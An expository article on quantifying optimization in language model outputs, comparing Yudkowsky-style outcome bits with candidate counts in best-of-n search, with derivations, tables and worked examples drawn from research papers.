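# Measuring optimization in language model outputs by how rare an equally good result is

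## Sampling, ranking and searching with a language model

A measure of optimization quantifies how far a process has pushed a result towards the good end of a ranking. In a simple case, a language model writes 1,000 solutions to a programming problem, and a program scores them all and keeps the best. We can then ask how much optimization is in the solution it keeps.

When a program picks the best of a thousand candidates written by a language model, the number of candidates may badly misstate how much optimization went into the result. If half of everything the model writes is just as good, the program could have stopped after two or three. A better estimate requires knowing what the model would have written anyway, what "best" means here, and how the program searched.

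### From tokens to whole responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

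The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, their product. Sampling token by token gives the same distribution as drawing a complete response at once, so we can talk about the model's distribution over responses even though nobody could list them all. Individual responses have tiny probabilities. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in $10^{150}$ whether it is good or bad, so the rarity of a particular string doesn't indicate its quality.

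Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. With temperature sampling, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is now the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and as it approaches zero the sampler always takes the most probable token. A temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. Truncated sampling removes the unlikely tokens. In the most common form, top-p, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9 or 0.95, and rescales what is left. Truncation helps because even a small chance of drawing a bad token at each step adds up over a long text. In Aboulalaâ's example, the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so a response of 500 tokens is practically certain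 to contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

With only four possible tokens, the adjustments work out like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p at 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
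| Top-p at 0.9, then temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same settings in a different order, and token C is possible in only one of them. The order varies in practice. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) applies temperature first in its main experiments, but notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, truncates first by default.

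The base policy is the model's distribution over responses to a given prompt, at fixed sampling settings, before any selection or search. ("Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Many papers call the base policy the "reference policy".) Changing the prompt or temperature changes the base policy, and so may change how rare a given solution is. Users can't always choose the sampling settings, and when they can't, the base policy depends on the provider's settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model silently ignores any temperature or top-p a user sends. A developer quoted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* got an error message from OpenAI's interface saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

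### Reward models and verifiers

Choosing the best of several responses requires a way to rank them. For open-ended work such as essays or advice, the ranking usually comes from a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for better responses. The reward model is usually another language model that developers have trained to score responses, often using people's choices between pairs of responses.

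Training on such choices teaches a reward model only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that raw scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. A score of 3.2 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. They replace each score with the probability that a fresh response from the same model to the same prompt would score lower. A response at 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the model's responses to that prompt, whatever scale the reward model uses. One minus this probability is the share of responses that score at least as high.

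When an answer is clearly right or wrong, a verifier can do the ranking. A verifier is a test that an output passes or fails, such as a suite of unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. It ranks outputs in two levels, with all passing outputs tied at the top. (Some authors also use the word for a trained model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Such a model gives a pass or fail only after someone picks a threshold.) The simple formulas in Jacobson and colleagues' method assume that scores vary continuously, so pass-or-fail scores, which produce ties, require the discrete distribution instead.

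Both kinds of ranking can be mistaken. A reward model can score flattery highly, and a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

### Three ways to search

Best-of-n, the procedure in the opening example, draws $n$ responses independently from the base policy, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing around 1,000 responses is realistic. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, cites an experiment in which best-of-1,024 with a reward model was competitive with a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

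Step-by-step search scores responses before they are finished. Beam search keeps a few partial responses, extends each by a token or a reasoning step, and drops all but the most promising extensions. Tree search can also return to an earlier point and try another branch, which suits it to proofs, but it needs a way to evaluate partial responses, such as a process verifier that scores intermediate steps.

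In revision, the model receives its earlier attempt, often with feedback such as a compiler's error message, and writes a new version. This can repeat over many turns. Welleck and colleagues judge that revision works best when the feedback adds information from outside the model, and they report mixed results when a model relies only on its own criticism of its reasoning.

Best-of-n is by far the easiest of these methods to analyse, because every candidate is an independent draw from one known distribution. In a tree search or a chain of revisions, later attempts depend on earlier ones and the program abandons some attempts before finishing them, so it isn't obvious what $n$ would be.

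### Bits and nats

The shares involved can be extremely small. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example that it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms make such numbers easier to compare. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the share. A result that half of all draws would match is worth 1 bit, one that 1 in 1,024 would match is worth 10 bits, and one that 1 in a million would match is worth about 20 bits.

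Bits also add when two properties are independent, because the shares of solutions with each property multiply. If one solution in eight passes the tests and, independently, one in four runs fast enough, then one in 32 does both, and the 3 bits for correctness and 2 bits for speed add up to 5. If every correct solution were also fast, one in eight would do both, and the total would be only 3 bits.

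Machine learning papers often use natural logarithms instead, which give a result in nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mention in a footnote to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that all their logarithms are to base $e$. One nat is $1/\ln 2$, or 1.443 bits, so a thousand candidates come to $\ln 1{,}000 = 6.91$ nats, or 9.97 bits.

### What hangs on the choice of measure

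There are three ways to answer the question about the 1,000 solutions. The first, Yudkowsky's approach applied to language models, takes the share $q$ of the base policy's responses that would be at least as good as the one the program kept, and reports $\log_2(1/q)$, the outcome bits. The second is the selection count, the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 10 bits here regardless of the candidates' quality. The third applies to the whole procedure rather than one solution, and measures how far its distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy, usually by the KL divergence, an average log ratio of the probabilities under the two distributions.

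The answers can differ widely. If half of the model's solutions pass every test and the program treats all passing solutions as equally good, the count is still 10 bits, but the solution the program keeps is worth only 1 bit.

A measure of how rare an equally good result is can be used to compare search methods. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model revises a solution until a revision changes nothing, then starts a new one from scratch. They compared it with plain majority voting, where the model writes independent solutions and the most common answer wins. At equal compute, the two reached the same accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with the revising method at 84.6%. But the revising method produced only about a sixth as many finished solutions to vote with, so counting those would make it appear to have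 searched much less. Counting revisions too doesn't obviously help, because 49% of first revisions exactly reproduced the earlier solution, and an identical copy probably shouldn't count as another candidate. Comparing accuracy at equal compute is a fair way to compare the methods' efficiency, but it doesn't measure how unusual the resulting answers are.

Another use of the measure is to limit how strongly a program selects on a flawed score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second on its labels, and then optimized against the second. Too much optimization against the second model's imperfect score can make the results worse by the first model's standard. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026)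 explains how this can happen even when correct answers score higher on average. If correct answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a correct answer outscores a wrong one about two times in three. But among 500 of each, the highest-scoring wrong answer typically scores around 6 and the highest-scoring correct one around 4, so the program almost always keeps a wrong answer.

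Capping the amount of selection is a sensible precaution, but it requires a way to measure selection. The number of draws is the easiest measure to cap. Training methods more often penalise the KL divergence from the reference policy, on the grounds that a model that stays close to that policy also keeps most of its abilities. Neither number directly measures how extreme the chosen answer's score was, and in the example above the extreme scores cause the damage.

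The measure also helps separate how much of a result was found at inference time, while running the model, from how much was already in the model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls how often a base model generates optimal responses its "coverage", and ties the performance of best-of-n to it. Best-of-n can return only what the base policy produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that whether it finds a rare output depends on that output's probability under the base policy and on the number of draws. If one attempt in three produces a solution as good as the one kept, nearly all the optimization happened in training, and the kept solution measures 1.6 bits. If one attempt in a thousand does, a run of 1,000 draws will find such a solution 63% of the time, and the search accounts for a good part of the result. At one in a million,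 only about one such run in a thousand would succeed, so a program that returned such a solution after 1,000 draws was either very lucky or doing something other than best-of-n.

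## The first view: score an output by how rarely the base model does as well

Yudkowsky's definition needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a measure, which gives every set of outcomes a size. If there are finitely many outcomes, the measure can be a count. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he takes the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divides its size by the size of the whole space. This fraction is the relative size of the target that the process hit, and the optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal.

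Counting outcomes that tie with the result makes a big difference. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence that had about a one-in-a-billion chance. If nobody prefers one sequence to another, they all tie and the result scores zero bits, but if someone wanted exactly that sequence, it scores 30 bits.

The number of bits does not depend on the stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, on which the fate of the world depends. Forcing it into the right position counts as one bit, the same as for a lamp switch, because half of the possible positions are right.

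### Eight outcomes, counted and weighted

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes. If a process achieves the second best, two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 2/8 and the score is $\log_2(8/2)=2$ bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight outcomes are at least as good.

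They then replace the count with a default distribution $p$, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. For an outcome $x$,

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{x' \succeq x} p(x'),$$

where the sum runs over every outcome $x'$ at least as good as $x$. The share is now the default probability of doing at least this well, and counting is the special case in which all outcomes are equally likely. The 2008 post already allows for this, since it describes the measure as giving the "unoptimized probabilities". Writing the default distribution into the formula makes it harder to forget that somebody has to choose one.

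The choice can change the score a lot. The table shows scores for the same eight outcomes, calculated first by counting and then with a default distribution under which good outcomes are rare.

| Outcome | Share by counting | Bits | Default probability | Share under the default | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 6 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2 | 3/64 | 4/64 | 4 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 | 4/64 | 8/64 | 3 |
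| 4th | 4/8 | 1 | 8/64 | 16/64 | 2 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 | 16/64 | 32/64 | 1 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 | 16/64 | 48/64 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 | 8/64 | 56/64 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 | 8/64 | 64/64 | 0 |

An action can usually lead to more than one outcome. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score an action $a$ by averaging over what it produces:

$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\mathrm{OP}(x),$$

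where $p_a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ once the agent takes the action. If we score by counting, an action that always brings about the second-best outcome gets 2 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst gets 1.5, the average of 3 and 0.

### Ranking a response among fresh draws

To apply this to a language model, fix a prompt $x$ and let the outcomes be the model's possible responses. The base policy $\pi_0$ supplies the default distribution. A reward model, a verifier or a human judge supplies the ranking. The share for a response $y$ is then

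$$q(y \mid x) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,y' \succeq y\,\right],$$

the probability that a fresh response $y'$ is at least as good, and the response is worth $\log_2(1/q)$ outcome bits.

Suppose a search produces a program, and we rank programs by how many tests they pass, breaking ties by running time. We draw 2,000 fresh programs from the base policy and find that 5 do at least as well. The estimated share is 5/2,000, or one in 400, so the program scores about 8.6 bits. The fresh programs have to be separate from those the search compared. The winner of a best-of-1,000 run is always the best of its own thousand, so ranking it among them would give a share of 1/1,000 (barring ties), however ordinary it was.

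Formally, the default could also be a uniform choice among strings of tokens. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a readable answer of 500 tokens would score thousands of bits, nearly all of them due to the model's training. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a default closer to the base policy. In it, Yudkowsky says that people judging a solution presume a base level of intelligence and measure only the improbability of solutions that would take them some effort. They give little credit for an obvious solution, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Here the base policy sets the base level, so an answer that the model often matches scores low, even if no human could have written it. This default is open to objections, but the split between search and training depends on it.

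Some training methods already use a number very close to $q$. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each response's reward with the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use the probability that the response beats a fresh one, with a tie counting as half a win. When scores practically never tie, one minus either number is $q$. When they do tie, the conventions come apart. Suppose half of the base policy's responses pass a verifier:

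| Share used | Passing response | Failing response |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good ($q$) | 0.5, or 1 bit | 1, or 0 bits |
| Better, plus half of the ties (one minus the *InfAlign* number) | 0.25, or 2 bits | 0.75, or 0.42 bits |
| Strictly better (one minus the quantile reward) | 0, or infinitely many bits | 0.5, or 1 bit |

Only the top row shows how often the base policy does as well. Neither training method was designed to report $\log_2(1/q)$, so this isn't a fault in either, and Matrenok and colleagues give a separate derivation for rewards with only a few possible values. But anyone who uses the methods' numbers to measure optimization needs to include ties.

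### The equivalent number of draws

The reciprocal $1/q$ is the average number of fresh draws the base policy needs to do as well. Each draw succeeds independently with probability $q$, so the first success comes on draw $k$ with probability $(1-q)^{k-1}q$, and the average of $k$ is $1/q$. The base policy would need 400 draws on average to match the program worth 8.6 bits, and 1,024 to match a result worth 10 bits.

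If a draw costs one cent, matching a 10-bit result by plain sampling costs about \$10 on average, a 20-bit result about \$10,000 and a 30-bit result about \$10 million. The number of draws needed varies widely. For a 10-bit result, half of all attempts succeed within 710 draws, while about one in twenty takes more than 3,000.

The draws from the base model are hypothetical, so the score doesn't depend on how the output was actually found. If the base policy would write a proof once in a million attempts, the proof is worth about 20 bits even if a tree search found it in fifty steps. Some of the first readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* saw this as a defect. One commenter complained that the metric ignores the number of trials, and suggested that it was mostly a function of the size of the problem space. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that he wasn't trying to describe how hard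 a space is to search, because that depends on which mind is searching.

### What the measure can do without

The best argument for this view is that it can score a result no matter how anyone found it. Outcome bits depend only on the final answer, so the duplicate revisions in Bilal and colleagues' experiment don't affect the score. The same procedure works for an answer from a tree search, another model or a person who edited a draft by hand.

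This measure also requires little of a judge, who only has to decide whether a fresh response is at least as good as the one under test. If a teacher compares an essay with 100 fresh essays and finds 12 of them at least as good, the estimated share is 0.12 and the essay scores about 3.1 bits. People find such comparisons easier than scoring on an absolute scale, and the result has the same meaning for an essay as for a proof.

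Because $q$ depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if we double every reward, square positive rewards, or take their exponentials. Balashankar and colleagues prove that their own rank-based score stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the reward. An average gain in reward can change under these transformations. If one developer reports a gain of 2 points and another reports 200, the two may have found exactly the same responses and used different units.

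Experimental results support Jacobson and colleagues' warning about comparing raw scores across prompts. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 10 random prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness, then plotted the reward model's scores against the responses' ranks. If the scores had tracked rank perfectly, the points for every prompt would have fallen on one straight line. For most prompts, the points were far from that line, and by different amounts.

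Throwing away the scale of the rewards doesn't seem to hurt training much. When Balashankar and colleagues trained a model directly on rank-based scores, it reached a better trade-off between beating the base model and staying close to it than rival methods did on two datasets, and matched them on a third. However, they measured performance by win rate, which suits a rank-based method because both ignore margins of victory. Matrenok and colleagues avoided this bias in a coding experiment by measuring the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. Training on ranks raised it from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 26.1% for a method that fits differences in raw reward and 30.2% for one that learns only which of two responses is better. The methods differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be credited to ranks, but it would be odd for training on ranks to come out ahead if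 ranks discarded most of the useful information.

A drawback of discarding the scale is that the best response gets the same number of outcome bits whether it is barely better than the second best or a hundred times better.

### The top of the scale

The maximum score depends on what share of the base model's outputs tie for best. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the Sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads. Similarly, if programs are ranked only by whether they pass a verifier, and half of the base policy's programs pass, no program can score more than 1 bit, however elegant it is or however long the search took. A ranking that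 also rewarded speed or clarity would allow higher scores.

Without ties, scores can run much higher. A discussion under Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) considers outcomes spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Any exact number has probability zero, but every result except 0 has a finite score because the calculation uses the probability of getting a result at least as good. A result of 0.001 scores about 10 bits, and a result of exactly 0 scores infinitely many.

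A language model's responses are discrete, so the maximum score is usually finite. If there is one best response and the base policy writes it with probability $2^{-500}$, that response scores 500 bits. The score can be infinite if the response comes from another source. If a person writes an answer better than anything the base policy could produce, $q$ is zero, and the formula doesn't show how much better the answer is.

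### The score of an unselected response

The score is zero only when $q=1$, which means that everything the base policy might write is at least as good. This is true only of the worst possible response, or one that ties with it. So even a response sampled from the base policy with no selection nearly always gets a positive score.

To find the average score, we can line up all the base policy's responses from best to worst along a segment of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing a response is then the same as picking a random point on the segment. The response's $q$ is the distance from the best end to the far edge of the stretch that contains the point. If there are no ties and every response has a tiny probability, the far edge and the point are practically in the same place, so $q$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Balashankar and colleagues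 prove this for an idealised model with a continuous range of responses, and the result holds for any base policy and reward model.

The chance that an unselected response scores at least $b$ bits is the chance that $q$ is at most $2^{-b}$, which is just $2^{-b}$. Half of unselected responses score 1 bit or more, a quarter score 2 or more, and so on. The average is

$$\int_0^1 \log_2\frac{1}{q}\,dq = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.443 \text{ bits}.$$

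The average is higher than the median of 1 bit because a few responses score a great deal. (Averaging the equivalent draws instead of the bits would be hopeless: the integral of $1/q$ from 0 to 1 is infinite.)

Formally, $q$ is a p-value for the hypothesis that the response came straight from the base policy, because a p-value is the probability, under some hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The negative logarithm of a p-value is called an S-value, or surprisal. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, give its average as 1 nat, or 1.443 bits, when the hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniform, and describe this average as the expected noise in the measurement.

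Subtracting 1.44 from every score would make unselected responses average zero. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the equivalent correction for surprisals in the 1950s, but Greenland and Rafi decided against it because it makes some scores negative. For language models, the corrected score would be negative whenever $q$ is above $1/e$, about 37%, which is the case for 63% of unselected responses. A response at the base policy's median would score −0.44. The corrected score would also no longer convert directly into a number of equivalent draws.

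Ties cause a bigger problem. If the base policy passes a verifier with probability $p$, a passing response scores $\log_2(1/p)$ and a failing one scores 0, so an unselected response averages $p\log_2(1/p)$. This average is 0.5 bits at a pass rate of one half and never exceeds 0.53. Subtracting 1.44 would give a passing response −0.44 bits at a pass rate of one half, even though no response can do better. Even without ties, the baseline is lower when there are few outcomes. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, a random one averages 1.09 bits, and with a thousand the average is 1.436. Greenland and Rafi describe the same effect in statistics, where p-values from discrete data tend to be too large, so the S-value gives only the minimum information against the hypothesis.

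The uncorrected score is therefore the better one to report for a single response. For a method, it makes sense to compute the base policy's average score under the same ranking and report it alongside the method's score. When two methods use the same prompts and the same ranking, the baseline cancels out of the difference between their scores.

The measure also hardly distinguishes a mediocre response from a terrible one, because everything in the worse half of the base policy's range scores between 0 and 1 bit. Balashankar and colleagues study an attacker who draws several responses and keeps the worst, as people do when they try to get a model to write something harmful. Ranked by quality, the worst of four responses averages 0.36 bits, less than the average for a response drawn without selection. To measure how hard the attacker optimized, we have to reverse the ranking so that it reflects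 the attacker's preferences.

### One output and the average for a method

A high score can be pure luck. If a program draws a single response and returns it without comparing it with anything, that response still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being among the best 1/1,024 of what the base policy writes, and so of scoring at least 10 bits. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2020) compares the surprise of $s$ bits to that of $s$ heads in a row from a fair coin. Ten heads in a row would be surprising in only ten tosses, but a service that answers a million requests a day, with one draw for each, would return nearly a thousand responses worth 10 bits or more every day. A score of 10 bits correctly describes how rare such a good response is, but it doesn't by itself prove that a search took place.

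To describe a method, we need its average score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrated the difference between scoring a single result and scoring a method with a puzzle that has eight equally likely states. Six tie for worst, one is better and one is best. A solver that always reaches the best state scores 3 bits every time. Another solver sometimes reaches the best state and sometimes the second best, and in three runs it scores 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2.33. But this solver may reach the best state 99.99% of the time and have been unlucky in those three runs. The commenter proposed keeping the original score for a single result and using its expected value for the solver's power. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later used the same kind of average for an action.

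For a language model, the score is averaged over repeated uses of the method and usually over many prompts. With best-of-n, this average grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Averaging also makes modest optimization easier to detect. When there are no ties, an unselected response's score has a mean and standard deviation of 1.44 bits, so the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.14 bits. A quarter of unselected responses score at least 2 bits, so a single score of 2 is little evidence of optimization. But an average of 2 bits over 100 prompts is about four standard errors above the unselected mean, which is unlikely to be luck.

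Adding up the scores instead of averaging them is riskier. A hundred unselected responses have an expected total of 144 bits, so a large total isn't in itself evidence of selection. The total can also overstate how rare the combined result is. The second solver's three runs add up to 7 bits because only 4 of the 512 possible combinations of states are at least as good on every run. But 7 of the 512 combinations have a total of 7 bits or more, because the one best state could have come in any of the three runs. If we rank combinations by their totals, the result scores only 6.2 bits. Greenland and Rafi made the corresponding correction to their own work, after earlier drafts had called S-values from independent studies additive.

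An average score can hide how reliable a method is. Suppose one method's answers always rank exactly at the top-quarter mark, while another method gives a one-in-256 answer a quarter of the time and the worst possible answer otherwise. Both average 2 bits, but most users would prefer the first. If the ranking comes with a utility function, which assigns a numerical value to each outcome, *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests calculating a plan's expected utility and asking how rare an expected utility that high is among all possible plans. This accounts for reliability, but it requires numerical values, while the outcome-based score needs only a ranking.

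## The second view: count the candidates that were compared

The second view measures optimization by the selection count, which is $\log_2 n$ bits for a choice among $n$ candidates. We can calculate it before reading any of the responses.

Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic for evolution in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), a year before he proposed measuring outcomes. If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays the same size, all but 2 of the children must die or fail to reproduce. Each bit halves the possibilities, so going from 16 to 2 takes 3 bits. He calls this a speed limit and not an average, because the survivors aren't always the fittest. He puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, which corresponds to four children per pair, although many mammals have more. (After a simulation failed to match it, he withdrew his estimate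 of how much useful DNA this limit could sustain, but not the limit itself.) For language models too, the number of candidates gives only the maximum amount of selection, and the actual amount depends on how well the program chose among them.

### The case for counting

The count is exact and can be read from the program's log, without any ranking or knowledge of what the base policy usually writes. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* recommended the number of trials because people can calculate it and it doesn't presume any knowledge of the unexplored parts of the search space.

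The commenter also objected that search spaces often have no natural size. Someone who wants the shortest program that prints the human genome could search all programs under 1 gigabyte or all programs under 10 gigabytes, and the choice would probably not change the difficulty. But if every program in the space is equally likely by default, the same solution scores about 72 billion more outcome bits in the larger space. This is a good argument against counting possible strings. It is much weaker when the base policy supplies the default distribution, because allowing longer responses hardly changes what a model writes.

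Counting also tracks cost. If every draw costs the same, each extra bit of selection doubles the bill.

### Power and effort

People have repeatedly complained that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of trials. Tim Tyler wrote in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) that the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search if we don't count evaluations, time and resources. A program that tries every possibility always finds the best one, so it gets the maximum score even if it takes a billion years.

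The dispute resumed in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A defender of the measure replied that time limits affect the outcome, and therefore the score. If someone is going to smash an AI within a year, and its exhaustive search needs longer than that, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that exhaustive search would then score differently with ten minutes to run than with ten years. They reached partial agreement that the score makes sense for a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, but not for an algorithm in the abstract. A language model's output always comes from a particular system, so this condition is easy to meet. However, the score still doesn't show how much computation the output took.

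A much later reply under *Measuring Optimization Power* separates power from effort. Power is the effect a mind has on the world, regardless of how it searches. Effort, also called optimization pressure, depends on the searcher and is roughly the number of rounds of search times the resources each round uses. On this reading, outcome bits measure power and the selection count measures effort, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Yudkowsky had a related distinction in mind in 2008. According to a later summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he wanted to define intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources needed to get it.

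The count covers only one kind of effort, though. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered the task of writing 10 million binary digits in which all neighbouring digits match. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so either scores 9,999,999 bits against a default of random strings. But a few lines of code can print one without comparing any alternatives, so the selection count is $\log_2 1 = 0$, which seems much more sensible than 9,999,999. However, a mathematician who thinks for a year and then writes down a single proof has also produced only one finished candidate, so the count is again zero and leaves out the year of thinking.

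### From the count to outcome bits

For best-of-n with independent draws and no ties, the count almost fixes the average number of outcome bits. The share $q$ of an unselected response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so $n$ draws amount to $n$ random points on a segment, and the winner is the point with the smallest $q$. (Beirami and colleagues use the same picture, measured from the other end, to derive the distribution of best-of-n outputs.) The smallest $q$ is above $t$ only if all $n$ are, so

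$$\Pr[q_{\text{win}} > t] = (1-t)^n.$$

To find the average score, it helps to work in nats for a moment. A single draw scores more than $s$ nats with probability $e^{-s}$. The lifetime of a light bulb that lasts 1 year on average and never ages follows the same rule: however long it has been burning, its chance of failing in the next minute stays the same. The winner has the highest of the $n$ scores, so its average score equals the average time until the last of $n$ bulbs fails. With $n$ bulbs burning, the first failure takes $1/n$ of a year on average. The others are as good as new, so the next failure takes another $1/(n-1)$, and so on until the last bulb, which takes 1. The total is $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits:

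$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q_{\text{win}}}\right] = \frac{H_n}{\ln 2} \approx \log_2 n + 0.83 \quad \text{for large } n.$$

The formula gives an average of 1.44 bits for an unselected response ($n=1$), 2.16 for the better of two, and 10.80 for the best of 1,000. The count for 1,000 candidates is 9.97 bits, which slightly underestimates the winner's average score and slightly overestimates the average gain from selection, 9.36 bits (10.80 minus 1.44). Individual runs vary by more than either difference. About nine in ten winners of best-of-1,000 score between 8.4 and 14.3 bits.

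### A ceiling for every selector

The formula assumes a selector that always picks the best candidate. A weaker result holds for any selector at all. The chance that one draw scores at least $b$ bits is at most $2^{-b}$, with or without ties. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of $n$ draws reaches $\log_2 n + k$ bits is at most $n \times 2^{-(\log_2 n + k)} = 2^{-k}$. A selector can return only what is among the $n$ draws. Therefore

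$$\Pr\left[\text{outcome bits} \ge \log_2 n + k\right] \le 2^{-k}.$$

This is true whether the selector is a perfect judge, a faulty reward model or a careless person, and the draws don't need to be independent. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a program that chooses one of $M$ prompts based on how they perform. If each prompt's chance of a large error is at most some small bound, the chosen prompt's chance is at most $M$ times that bound, however the program chooses.

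*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n makes no individual output more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, even when it breaks tied scores at random. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) relies on the same bound. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) argues that no selection algorithm can compete with a better policy when there are too few draws to make up for how rarely the base policy writes what the better policy would.

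The ceiling makes the count useful even to someone who cares only about outcomes. If a program regularly scores far above the ceiling set by its count, it must be doing something besides choosing among that many draws from the base policy.

### Repeated candidates and careless selectors

There is no comparable floor. A program can compare a great many candidates and get almost nothing for it.

If a program draws 1,000 responses and picks one at random, its selection count is 9.97 bits, but its output has the same distribution as a single draw and averages 1.44 outcome bits when there are no ties. Selecting by a score that is only weakly related to quality isn't much better.

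A good selector can't do much either if the candidates are all the same. According to Beirami and colleagues, repeats are unlikely when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For 1,000 draws, every response has to be much rarer than one in a million. Long essays easily meet this condition, but short answers often don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in up to 96 categories, such as trees and tools, eight times per category. One version of DeepSeek's V3 model, v3-0324, gave eight identical answers in 35 of the categories, while a later version, v3.2, did so in only 7. Choosing among eight answers counts as 3 bits for both versions, even in categories where all eight are identical and the choice makes no difference.

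Harder tasks can have the same problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with many correct solutions and a verifier that also identifies which solution it has received. In one set, the model must colour the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 128 of these problems eight times each and got all 1,024 attempts right, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. In another set, where the model writes Python code, the problems have several hundred correct solutions on average, but about 500 attempts at a problem found only one to four of them. If a user prefers some correct solutions to others, counting those attempts gives 9 bits of selection, even though the user has at most four correct solutions to choose from.

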